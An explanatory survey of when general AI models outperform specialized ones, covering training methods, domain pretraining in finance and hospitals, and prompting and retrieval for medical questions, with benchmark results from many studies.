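# When general AI models overtake specialized systems, and when they do not

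## General and specialized models, and what overtaking means

A *general model* is trained on broad data and offered for many unrelated tasks. The usual examples are frontier language models, the most capable of their time, which run today's chatbots. A *specialized model* has data, an architecture or a training method designed for one field or task, such as translation, weather forecasting or chess. For most of the history of AI, nearly all useful systems were specialized. General models now do much of the same work, better than specialized models in some fields and worse in others.

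The term *foundation model* is broader than *general model*, though writers often use it to mean the same thing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term, defined a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was BERT, a language model from Google that is of little use until someone trains it further on a particular task. BERT is not a general model, because nobody offers it for many unrelated jobs without that further training.

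### From pretraining to a working model

The making of a foundation model starts with *pretraining*. For most language models, software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, so as to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

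where xₜ is the token that in fact came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything, and the method scales to trillions of tokens.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the current training sequence in unusual detail. The team pretrained its largest model, with 375 billion weights, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. It then trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, with more long documents, reasoning and code. Finally, it adapted the model to particular kinds of work, which took about 13 days.

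Some adaptation methods don't change the model's weights. In *zero-shot* use, the prompt contains only instructions, and in *few-shot* use, it also contains a few worked examples. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used retrieval to help general models spot dangerous symptoms in patients' text messages. With each message, they supplied the eight most similar messages that physicians had already labeled.

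Other methods change the model's weights. *Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on examples of the target task. *Domain pretraining* trains a model on unlabeled text from one field, either from scratch or after earlier pretraining, and fine-tuning usually follows. *Distillation* trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. For example, *OPTIC* (2025) trains a BERT model on labels from GPT-4 to separate administrative patient messages from clinical ones.

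Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making highly scored behavior more probable, so it needs no worked answers. The score can come from a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A score from an automatic check is called a *verifiable reward*. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says its team used only automatic checks because every training prompt allowed one and the noise in a learned scorer could have obscured the training signal. This kind of training is also the usual way to produce a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers.

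The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning to turn its largest model into five separate experts, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. It then merged the experts' weights into one model, which took minutes and kept most of each expert's gains. So a general model may be a combination of specialists, and it differs from a specialized model more in the range of tasks it can do than in how it was made.

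### Where specialization sits

Specialization can sit in the training data, in the architecture and input format, or in the system around the model.

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT keep BERT's design but are specialized by their training data. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications* (Shifa, Ali and Foulger, 2025) reports that BioBERT was pretrained on biomedical abstracts and articles, and ClinicalBERT on hospital notes. Neither kind of text closely resembles a worried patient's message to a doctor, so a model can be specialized in medical text and still have been trained on the wrong kind for the task.

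TabPFN is specialized for one kind of input, tables. Given a table in which some rows have a known outcome, it predicts the outcome for the rest. The version in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, and encodes each cell partly by its rank among the values in its column. It cannot hold a conversation, but its training data are not specific to any field. According to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), the developers trained it on synthetic tables that they generated from random systems of cause and effect. TabPFN is therefore a *data-type foundation model*, meaning one trained on many datasets of a single kind.

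The third place is outside the weights, in a *specialized product*, which is a tool for one field built around a language model, with its own sources, prompts and interface. Basu and colleagues assembled something close to this from Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, by adding a safety prompt, a store of labeled messages, a content filter (which they modeled as letting every test message through) and a trained hazard classifier. The owner of such a product can switch to a better general model when one appears, while the owner of a domain-pretrained model has to repeat the training. This difference may be why the two fare so differently when general models improve.

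### Degrees of generality

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades the generality of AI systems from G.0 to G.5. A system at G.1 masters one task, at G.2 a family of related tasks, at G.3 several domains that require different abilities, and at G.5 everything a human mind can do. The paper rates the Go program AlphaGo at G.1, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since replaced, at G.3.

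| System | Training data | Input and output | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Chess positions and games | Board position in, move out | One game |
| Table model, such as TabPFN | Synthetic tables | Table in, predicted values out | Any field whose data fit a table |
| Medical language model, such as Google's MedGemma | Broad text, then medical material | Mainly text in, text out | Many language tasks, with medicine as the target |
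| Frontier language model | Web text, code, science, many languages | Text and often images in, mainly text out | Many unrelated tasks |

The chess engine is at the narrow end of the scale, and adding more games makes it only slightly more general. AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still calls it narrow because its skill at one game does not carry over to the next. The table model is hard to place on the scale because it does only one task, but does it for data as different as hospital records and explosives. MedGemma is specialized by training but keeps much of the range of the general model it is built on, so comparing it with a frontier model is partly a comparison between related kinds of model.

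Regulators have met the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed identifying foundation models by the breadth of their training data and the range of tasks they can do, but conceded that neither criterion gives a satisfying legal line. The EU's AI Act, in the passage that Open Future (2025) quotes, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds an indicator, which is that the model took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Generality is still the deciding criterion, so a model above the threshold can fall outside the category. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives models for transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as examples.

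### Four claims under one word

Someone who says that general models have overtaken specialists may be making any of these claims:

- Off the shelf: a general model with no training on the task beats a specialist trained for it.
- On equal data: the general model wins when both sides get the same task data.
- At equal cost: it wins when both sides have the same money or computing time to spend.
- In use: people switch to it, whatever the tests show.

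Whether a general model has overtaken a specialized one can depend on whether it is used off the shelf or trained on the same data. Suppose a hospital network receives 5 million patient messages a year and wants to see the urgent ones first. Nurses label 20,000 old messages at $1 each, and engineers fine-tune a small medical language model on them. With the number of false alarms held fixed across all the tests, this model catches 88 of every 100 urgent messages. A frontier model given only written instructions catches 84, so it has not overtaken the specialist off the shelf. When the engineers fine-tune the frontier model on the same 20,000 messages, it catches 91, so it has overtaken the specialist on equal data.

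Now suppose the small model costs $0.0002 a message to run and the frontier model $0.01. The specialist costs $21,000 in its first year, including labels, and handles all 5 million messages. The frontier model, even without fine-tuning, could handle only 2.1 million of them for the same money, so the specialist wins at equal cost. The result reverses at low volume. A practice with 50,000 messages a year would pay $500 a year for the frontier model, while the labels alone would cost $20,000, as much as forty years of using it. But the network's record software already includes a frontier model that drafts replies and translates, and the managers drop the classifier because they would rather maintain one tool than two. The general model has then overtaken the specialist in use, although it works from instructions alone and catches four fewer of every hundred urgent messages.

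Real studies of patient messages split in much the same way. Shifa and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, against BioBERT and ClinicalBERT on 280 messages from one health system in Illinois. On urgency, GPT-4o with prompting alone scored 90%, ahead of the fine-tuned ClinicalBERT at 79%. On the full task of assigning urgency and every applicable category, GPT-4o with prompting alone scored only 24%, against 43% for the fine-tuned ClinicalBERT. After fine-tuning on the same messages, GPT-4o reached 97.8%. The general model therefore led on only one of the two tasks with prompting alone, but on both when fine-tuned on the same data. The sample is tiny, though, and the specialized models were old and small, so a larger and newer medical model would have been harder to beat.

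*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge which of two messages is more urgent. On 1,502 pairs from a medical forum, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned for the task scored 85%, while GPT-OSS 120B, an untuned reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 77%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which breaks ties with probabilities that are not useful when they come from reasoning models. Qwen3 32B, a general model, dropped from 77% to 65% with its reasoning switched on. A cleaner comparison is between MedGemma 27B, which had medical pretraining, and Qwen3 32B, both tuned on the same data. They scored 76% and 77% before tuning, and 88% and 87% after it, so medical pretraining made almost no difference. It made more difference on a second set, which clinicians labeled directly, where MedGemma led by nine points before tuning and four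 after. But that set comes from a single inbox of 30 messages, so the four-point lead is weak evidence.

Basu and colleagues tested more recent models on 2,000 messages from Medicaid patients. GPT-5.5, zero-shot, caught 32% of the messages that physicians had judged hazardous and correctly passed 86% of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on labeled messages caught 42% of the hazardous messages but passed only 72% of the harmless ones. When it was set to pass at least 80% of the harmless messages, it caught 33% of the hazardous ones. Basu and colleagues warn that the comparison does not separate the effect of model type from that of access to task data. They required a tool to reach 80% on both measures before it could work without a physician. No tool they tried, alone or in combination, did so, which means one system can overtake another and still be unfit to work alone.

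The evidence on cost favors specialized models, at least for sorting text into fixed categories. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. The small models were about as accurate or better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Both general models are now out of date, but prices would have to fall very far to close that gap. Accuracy tests cannot establish which models people use, which requires other evidence such as purchases and usage records.

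Two other factors change a general model's score without changing its ability. *Elicitation* is the effort spent on prompts, examples, tools and computation to get a model's best performance, so careless prompting makes the model look worse than it is. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data, which makes it look better than it is. Both also distort the *lag*, the time from a specialized system's result to the first general model that matches it on the same test.

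Lags differ considerably between fields, which leaves the questions of which mechanisms close the gap and which keep it open. Scale is the best-known candidate for closing it, because of Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the thesis that general methods using more computation beat built-in expertise in the long run. Transfer between tasks, reinforcement learning and retrieval are also candidates. The gap may stay open because of private data, inputs that do not fit into text, the price of each answer, or something else.

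## Domain pretraining in finance and hospitals

Domain pretraining is the most direct way to make a language model a specialist. A team first gathers the field's documents, such as journal articles, company filings or hospital notes, and removes duplicates. It then decides how much general text to mix in, because the model also needs ordinary language. Much of the confusion about the method starts when teams evaluate the trained model. They can only show what the domain text contributed by comparing two models that differ only in that text, and many teams have not done this.

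### The early case

In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues made that comparison for four kinds of text. They started from RoBERTa, a general relative of BERT that learns by filling in randomly hidden words. They continued its training for one pass over biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), computer science papers (8.1 billion), news (6.7 billion) or Amazon reviews (2.1 billion). Then they fine-tuned both the adapted and the original RoBERTa on two classification tasks from each field.

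The adapted models scored higher on seven of the eight tasks, but the gains varied widely. On sorting citations by purpose, with 1,688 labeled examples, the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4, although the test set had only 139 examples. On finding relations between chemicals and proteins, it rose from 81.9 to 84.2. On sorting news stories by topic, it stayed at 93.9, probably because RoBERTa's original training data already included news and the task had 115,000 labeled examples. To check whether any extra training would have helped, Gururangan and colleagues also adapted RoBERTa to an unrelated field, and it did worse than the unadapted model on five of the eight tasks.

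Domain pretraining therefore helped most when the field's text differed from what the base model had trained on. General models now train on so much text that fewer fields have text unlike their training data. K2-Horizon's pretraining data, which includes scientific literature, has 15.1 trillion tokens, 2,000 times as many as the biomedical corpus of 2020.

### BloombergGPT

The financial data company Bloomberg tried domain pretraining on a much larger scale. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50.6 billion weights, trained from scratch on a roughly even mixture of financial and general text. Of the 363 billion financial tokens, 298 billion (82%) came from web pages on financially relevant sites, and the rest came from news (38 billion), company filings (14 billion), press releases (9 billion) and Bloomberg's own journalism (5 billion). The 345 billion general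 tokens came from web text, books, code, Wikipedia and similar sources. The corpus was proprietary, but other developers could have collected much of the financial web material themselves.

The supply of financial text also limited the model. Under the scaling rules the team used to balance model size against data, the best amount of data for its computing budget was about 1.1 trillion tokens, but the team had about 700 billion. It could have filled the gap with more general text, but it did not want the financial share to fall below half. It stopped training after 53 days and 569 billion tokens because the loss on held-out text was no longer improving.

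Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open general models, GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public financial tasks, and BLOOM, the best of the three, averaged 54.4. Most of that lead came from judging sentiment toward a particular company or topic, where BloombergGPT led by 22 points, and answering questions about earnings reports, where it led by seven. It led by less than a point on a standard set of news sentences and came second at finding names in credit agreements. Its biggest lead was on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, where it averaged 62.5 and OPT averaged 35.8. It also did best at matching companies in a text to their stock tickers.

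These results don't establish that the financial text was responsible. The three general models differed from BloombergGPT in size, data and amount of training, and two used less computation. They were also much weaker than the strongest general models of 2023.

A standard approximation gives a sense of how far. The number of arithmetic operations in training is about

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, which gives 2ND. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice as much again, or 4ND. For BloombergGPT,

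C ≈ 6 × (50.6 × 10⁹) × (569 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²³.

Wu and colleagues give a higher total for BloombergGPT, 2.36 × 10²³. To save memory, they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which adds about 2ND and accounts for nearly all of the difference. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimates about 2 × 10²⁵, or about 85 times the higher BloombergGPT total. That gap is probably far too large for financial text to make up for.

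### GPT-4 and small fine-tuned models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month as the BloombergGPT paper. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on eight financial datasets in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). The table gives GPT-4's best score with prompting alone, BloombergGPT's published score where one exists, and the score of a model trained on labeled examples of the task. The two question-answering rows show accuracy. The others show F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.

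| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a company or topic | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets about stocks | 72.1 | – | 72.0 |
| Headlines about gold prices | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Names in credit agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Relations between entities in filings | 46.9 | – | 56.3 |
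| Single questions about financial reports | 78.0 | – | 68.9 |
| Linked questions about earnings reports | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both had scores. It led by 33 points on linked questions about earnings reports. These questions require arithmetic over tables, so numerical reasoning mattered most there. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because outsiders could not run the model. Some of the public test data may also have been in GPT-4's training data. These problems could explain GPT-4's four-point lead on headlines, but they are very unlikely to explain the 33-point lead.

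The models trained on each task did much better against GPT-4. They led clearly on headlines, names and relations, and roughly tied on the three sentiment tasks. The best model at finding names in credit agreements was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 82.7 when trained on labeled financial agreements, but only 17.2 when trained on a general dataset. Labels from the right kind of document helped far more than BloombergGPT's hundreds of billions of tokens of financial text. However, BloombergGPT had only a few examples in its prompt, and might have caught up with fine-tuning on the same labels.

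Shah and Chava (2023), in *Zero is Not Hero Yet*, also found a large benefit from labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, which had no financial pretraining, for each of four tasks, and it beat GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on all four. With about 1,600 training sentences, RoBERTa scored 70 to GPT-3.5's 58 on judging whether central bankers' statements favored tighter or looser monetary policy. It scored 98 to 89 on news sentiment and 96 to 81 on identifying numerical forecasts in analysts' reports. The gap was narrowest on news sentiment, the only one of these three tasks whose data had long been public, and Shah and Chava suggest that contamination may have helped GPT-3.5 there.

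OpenAI has long since replaced both general models, so the scores are out of date. The advantage of training on labeled examples of a task has lasted longer, at least outside finance. In Valdes Gonzalez's 2026 comparison, small fine-tuned models still matched or beat much newer general models at classifying film reviews and news.

### Medical models and their base models

Medicine allows a cleaner test of the effect of domain text, because developers made many medical models by further training a known general model. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the exact models they came from. The models in each pair had the same design and size, between 7 and 70 billion weights, and differed only in the medical training. Where developers had disclosed the added material,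 it was mostly public, including research articles, clinical guidelines and exam questions.

Jeong and colleagues searched for the prompt format and worked examples that gave each model the best results on validation data. They tested the models on 22 sets of medical questions, eight of them based on clinical notes, and resampled the test questions to see which differences were larger than chance would produce. On the clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, tied in 16.7% and significantly worse in 56.7%. When the team fine-tuned both models in each pair, the medical ones gained an average of 1.6% in accuracy on questions of medical knowledge but showed no significant gain on clinical notes.

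Many developers had reported larger benefits, partly because of their methods. Jeong and colleagues reviewed the papers behind nine families of medical models and found that none had tested whether its gains were statistically significant. In one case, the developers fine-tuned their own model on an exam dataset and compared it with a rival they had only prompted. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the earlier study that Jeong and colleagues extended, found that using one fixed prompt for both the medical and general models and skipping significance tests can make medical training look more useful than it is.

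The general models may also have trained on the same public articles. By late 2024, the general Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was outscoring a medical model with 70 billion on a public leaderboard of medical questions. The medical model's developers had built it on the older Llama 2, and a better base apparently raised the score more than the medical text and the extra size combined.

Later results mostly agree. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) reports that small general models tended to beat medically specialized ones, especially at answering questions. After training on the same labels, the medical model MedGemma and the general model Qwen3 scored within a point of each other on the larger of Gatto and colleagues' two triage tests in 2026.

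### Lang1 and hospital records

Privacy rules keep nearly all hospital notes off the web, and the notes look little like journal articles. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models with 100 million to 7 billion weights. The team trained Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and 627 billion tokens of web text. Clinical text made up 11% of the corpus, compared with 51% financial text in BloombergGPT's.

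The team tested Lang1 on five predictions that hospitals need in daily work:

- whether a patient will return within 30 days of discharge
- whether a patient will die in the hospital
- how long a patient will stay
- how heavy a patient's burden of other illnesses is
- whether the insurer will refuse to pay

Each task used data from between 88,000 and 421,000 real patients. In a revised version of the paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results on notes from 2024, later than anything in the pretraining data. They measure AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

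| Model | Weights | Training on the task | Mean AUROC over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | Fine-tuned | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Fine-tuned | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Not disclosed | None | 59.5% |

Without training on the tasks, the general models did poorly on everything except mortality, where DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2%, within two points of Lang1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that published case reports, which are part of the web text that general models train on, cover the warning signs of death well. DeepSeek R1 did worst on insurance denial. Little public text is likely to connect the wording of a hospital note with an insurer's later decision.

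Lang1's reading comprehension improved as it was pretrained on clinical text, but its zero-shot predictions on the five tasks stayed close to chance, probably because the text rarely contains the answer. A discharge note cannot record whether the patient came back three weeks later, so a model can learn to predict every word of it without learning to predict readmission. *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, warns that models that generate a patient's future medical record are roughly where language models were between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that they lack the calibration that clinical use requires. When a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them go on to have the outcome.

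Most of Lang1's ability to predict readmission came from labeled data. A model of the same design that started from random weights came within 4.7 points of Lang1 when both were fine-tuned on all 362,259 labeled notes. Pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. With only 100 labeled notes, Lang1 led by 17.9 points over a Llama model of the same size that had continued its training on biomedical text. Lang1 stayed ahead of that model at every sample size, so published medical writing was a poor substitute for hospital notes. The advantage carried over to records from a Boston hospital, where Lang1 again beat the general Llama 3.2 1B after fine-tuning.

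The size of Lang1's lead over general models is less certain. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better without training on the tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight model with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Full fine-tuning might have narrowed the five-point gap. The researchers built both Lang1 and the test, and outsiders cannot inspect the patient data.

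*ReMedi* (2026) provides separate evidence for the weak zero-shot results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from Google, predicted death for nearly every patient when asked for a direct answer. When asked to reason step by step, it reached 68% accuracy on mortality but predicted readmission for nearly everyone. The paper calls such results "near-random guessing", which slightly understates the 68% accuracy. The model failed partly because it lacked information about how common each outcome was, which labeled examples provide. The fine-tuned ReMedi model did best on all three of the paper's tasks.

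### When domain text still pays

The contrast between Lang1 and the other medical models suggests that private text is more valuable than text that is merely specialized. BloombergGPT and most of the medical models were trained largely on documents that general developers could also collect, and better general models soon caught up. General developers cannot easily collect the NYU Langone notes used to train Lang1. A hospital could still fine-tune a strong general model on its own notes, so its lasting advantage is the data, whichever model it trains.

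Small models can gain the most from domain pretraining, because they have less capacity to learn a specialized field from general text. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) reports that clinical models with 345 million weights, fine-tuned on limited labels, substantially outperformed much larger general models that were prompted to do the task. Pretraining on clinical text also let small models match or beat much larger ones trained on general text. In the emergency-department results, however, the small general models usually won, so small size alone does not guarantee a gain from domain pretraining.

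The returns from domain pretraining diminish quickly, even with private text and an unusual task. Lang1's predecessor, NYUTron, was a BERT model with 109 million weights. According to *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), it scored between 78.7% and 94.9% on the same five kinds of prediction. Lang1-1B has nine times as many weights and trained on a corpus with 14.5 times as much clinical text, yet its average score is only slightly higher. Its main practical advantage is that one model can handle all five tasks, whereas NYUTron needed a separate model for each. Both may be near the limit of what can be predicted from the notes, which would give general models a fixed target to reach.

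Cost matters too, because a domain-pretrained model goes out of date. *FinGPT* (2023) puts BloombergGPT's training at 650,000 hours of chip time and $2.67 million, and notes that a changing market would require costly retraining. Lang1-1B cost about $180,000. By the formula above, it took about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a ninetieth of BloombergGPT's total by the same formula. A large hospital system can afford to repeat that every few years, but it also needs thousands of past cases with known outcomes, because without them Lang1's predictions were little better than chance.

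## Prompting and retrieval for medical and legal questions

Prompting and retrieval can adapt a general model to a field without further training. By the end of 2023, a general model using prompting alone had outscored the best medical model on exam questions. Many doctors and lawyers now use specialized products built on retrieval, but researchers still disagree about whether those products outperform general models. In June 2026, two studies of the same medical product reached opposite conclusions.

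### Exam questions

The standard test is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the likely diagnosis or the best next step, with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced the test in *What Disease Does This Patient Have?* (2021). Their best system, which searched medical textbooks for relevant passages and gave them to BioBERT to choose an answer, scored 36.7%.

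Microsoft made PubMedBERT more specialized than BioBERT by training it from scratch on biomedical abstracts and building its vocabulary from the same text. BioBERT had inherited BERT's general vocabulary, which breaks many drug and disease names into meaningless fragments. Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang's *LinkBERT* (2022) reports a MedQA score of 38.1% for PubMedBERT, hardly better than BioBERT's. These models were good at recognizing medical terms, but an exam question often takes several steps of inference, from symptoms to a disease and from the disease to a drug, which was probably too much for models of their size.

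The next big jump came from a general model. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports a score of 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, more than 17 points above the previous record. The same paper introduced Med-PaLM, which became better known but did not set the exam record. Med-PaLM kept Flan-PaLM's weights fixed and added a short learned prefix to the prompt. Google tuned the prefix on a small set of examples from clinicians, mainly to make long answers safer and more useful.

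Google then fine-tuned a newer base model on medical questions to make Med-PaLM 2, which scored 86.5% in 2023. GPT-4, with plain instructions and no medical training, scored about five points lower. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites Med-PaLM 2's score in arguing that developers had worked hard on accuracy and neglected harm.

### Medprompt

Researchers at Microsoft closed the gap without changing GPT-4's weights. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined three steps into a procedure called Medprompt:

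1. For each exam question, software finds the five most similar questions in MedQA's training set and puts them in the prompt as worked examples.
2. The training questions come with answers but no explanations, so GPT-4 writes its own reasoning for each one in advance. The software throws away any reasoning that ends in the wrong answer.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. This cancels out any tendency to favor, say, the first option.

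GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2%. The reasoning GPT-4 wrote itself added the most, 3.4 points. Including worked examples added 2.2 points, the vote added 2.1, and choosing similar examples instead of random ones added less than a point.

The small gain from voting is informative. If the five answers were independent and each had an 88% chance of being right, the chance that at least three were right would be

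Σₖ₌₃⁵ C(5, k) × 0.88ᵏ × 0.12⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 98.6%.

The actual score was more than eight points lower because GPT-4 tended to make the same mistake whatever the order of the options. Voting removes random errors but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* correctly describes Medprompt as evidence that a general model can match or exceed medical fine-tuning with prompting alone. But Medprompt used thousands of labeled MedQA questions, so the result was closer to a comparison on equal data than a test of an off-the-shelf model. Medprompt supplied that data through the prompt instead of using it to update the weights. *OpenMedLM* later found that prompting openly available models could also beat fine-tuning, so the result didn't depend on GPT-4.

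Reasoning models then made most of the procedure unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on MedQA with a minimal prompt, and it scored 96.0%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to work through intermediate steps and check them, so it didn't need examples of reasoning to imitate. Worked examples in the prompt tended to lower its scores. Voting could still help a little, but each extra vote required another long answer.

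MedQA no longer separates the leading systems. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the medical AI company OpenEvidence tested its new model Darwin on 660 MedQA questions in 2026, and Darwin answered all of them correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, missing two, five and six questions respectively. The questions have been public for years, so contamination may have raised some of these scores.

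High exam scores don't carry over fully to clinical work. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites BRIDGE, a test of 95 language models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest proprietary models in that test were unreliable on everyday documentation. Training models on medical data doesn't reliably fix this. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, every medical model except MedGemma did no better than several of the general ones. However, the models differed in age and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training.

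### How a retrieval product answers a question

OpenEvidence is the best-known specialized product for doctors. Its main rivals include UpToDate Expert AI, which draws on a long-established medical reference work. Such products depend mostly on retrieval-augmented generation.

The company first splits its library of guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries into passages. A small model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector as well. In the standard design, the software then ranks the passages by cosine similarity,

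cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q is the vector for the question and d the vector for a passage. The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The top passages go into the prompt, and a language model writes an answer from them with citations.

More searching takes more time. According to TechTarget, OpenEvidence's default model, Osler, answers in under five seconds. Its Sackett model does more rounds of searching and takes about 30 seconds, and its Snow model takes about five minutes to write a full report.

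Retrieval can supply findings newer than the model's training data, and it gives the doctor sources to check. It also appears to have nearly eliminated invented references, at least in OpenEvidence. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 references that the product returned for 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references supported the claims attached to them, which is the more common worry with a real citation.

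Retrieval can also make an answer worse, because cosine similarity measures whether a passage is on topic, not whether it is correct. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* gives the example of stents for stable angina, a kind of chest pain. Doctors long assumed that opening a blocked artery was the obvious treatment, until the COURAGE trial challenged that view. For some years afterward, papers favoring stents still outnumbered those against them, so a similarity search would have returned mostly the outdated view. The article also cites experiments by Javadi and colleagues in which contradictory documents cut the accuracy of retrieval systems by up to 20%. The systems tended to blend the conflicting claims into one answer without pointing out the conflict.

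Retrieval is riskiest when the language model can already answer correctly without it. Almost any relevant passage helps a weak model, but a strong model may do better with no passage than with a poor one. As general models improve at medicine, retrieval therefore has to be better to be worth adding.

### General models ahead: the *Nature Medicine* study

Eric Oermann's laboratory at NYU Langone Health, which also worked on Lang1, tested whether the retrieval products were as good as their makers claimed. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues posted a first version of the study in December 2025 as *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on June 12, 2026, as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The final study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro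 and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI.

The team used 500 MedQA questions and 500 conversations from HealthBench, a test by OpenAI in which graders check each answer against criteria written by physicians. It also used 100 questions that NYU Langone clinicians had asked the hospital's internal version of GPT during routine care. The two clinical products did worse than the three general models on all three sets.

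The clinicians' own questions are the best evidence, because no model could have trained on them. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, with three ratings for each answer. The scale ran from 1 to 4 and covered correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers' reply to reviewers, in the *Peer Review File* that the journal released, gives the averages:

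| System | Mean rating (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. Every significant difference was between a top-three system and a bottom-three system. Google AI Overview, the summary shown above Google's search results, was an extra comparison and did about as well as the medical products. The bottom three systems all write short answers from search results, so their low ratings may reflect that style of product more than medical specialization.

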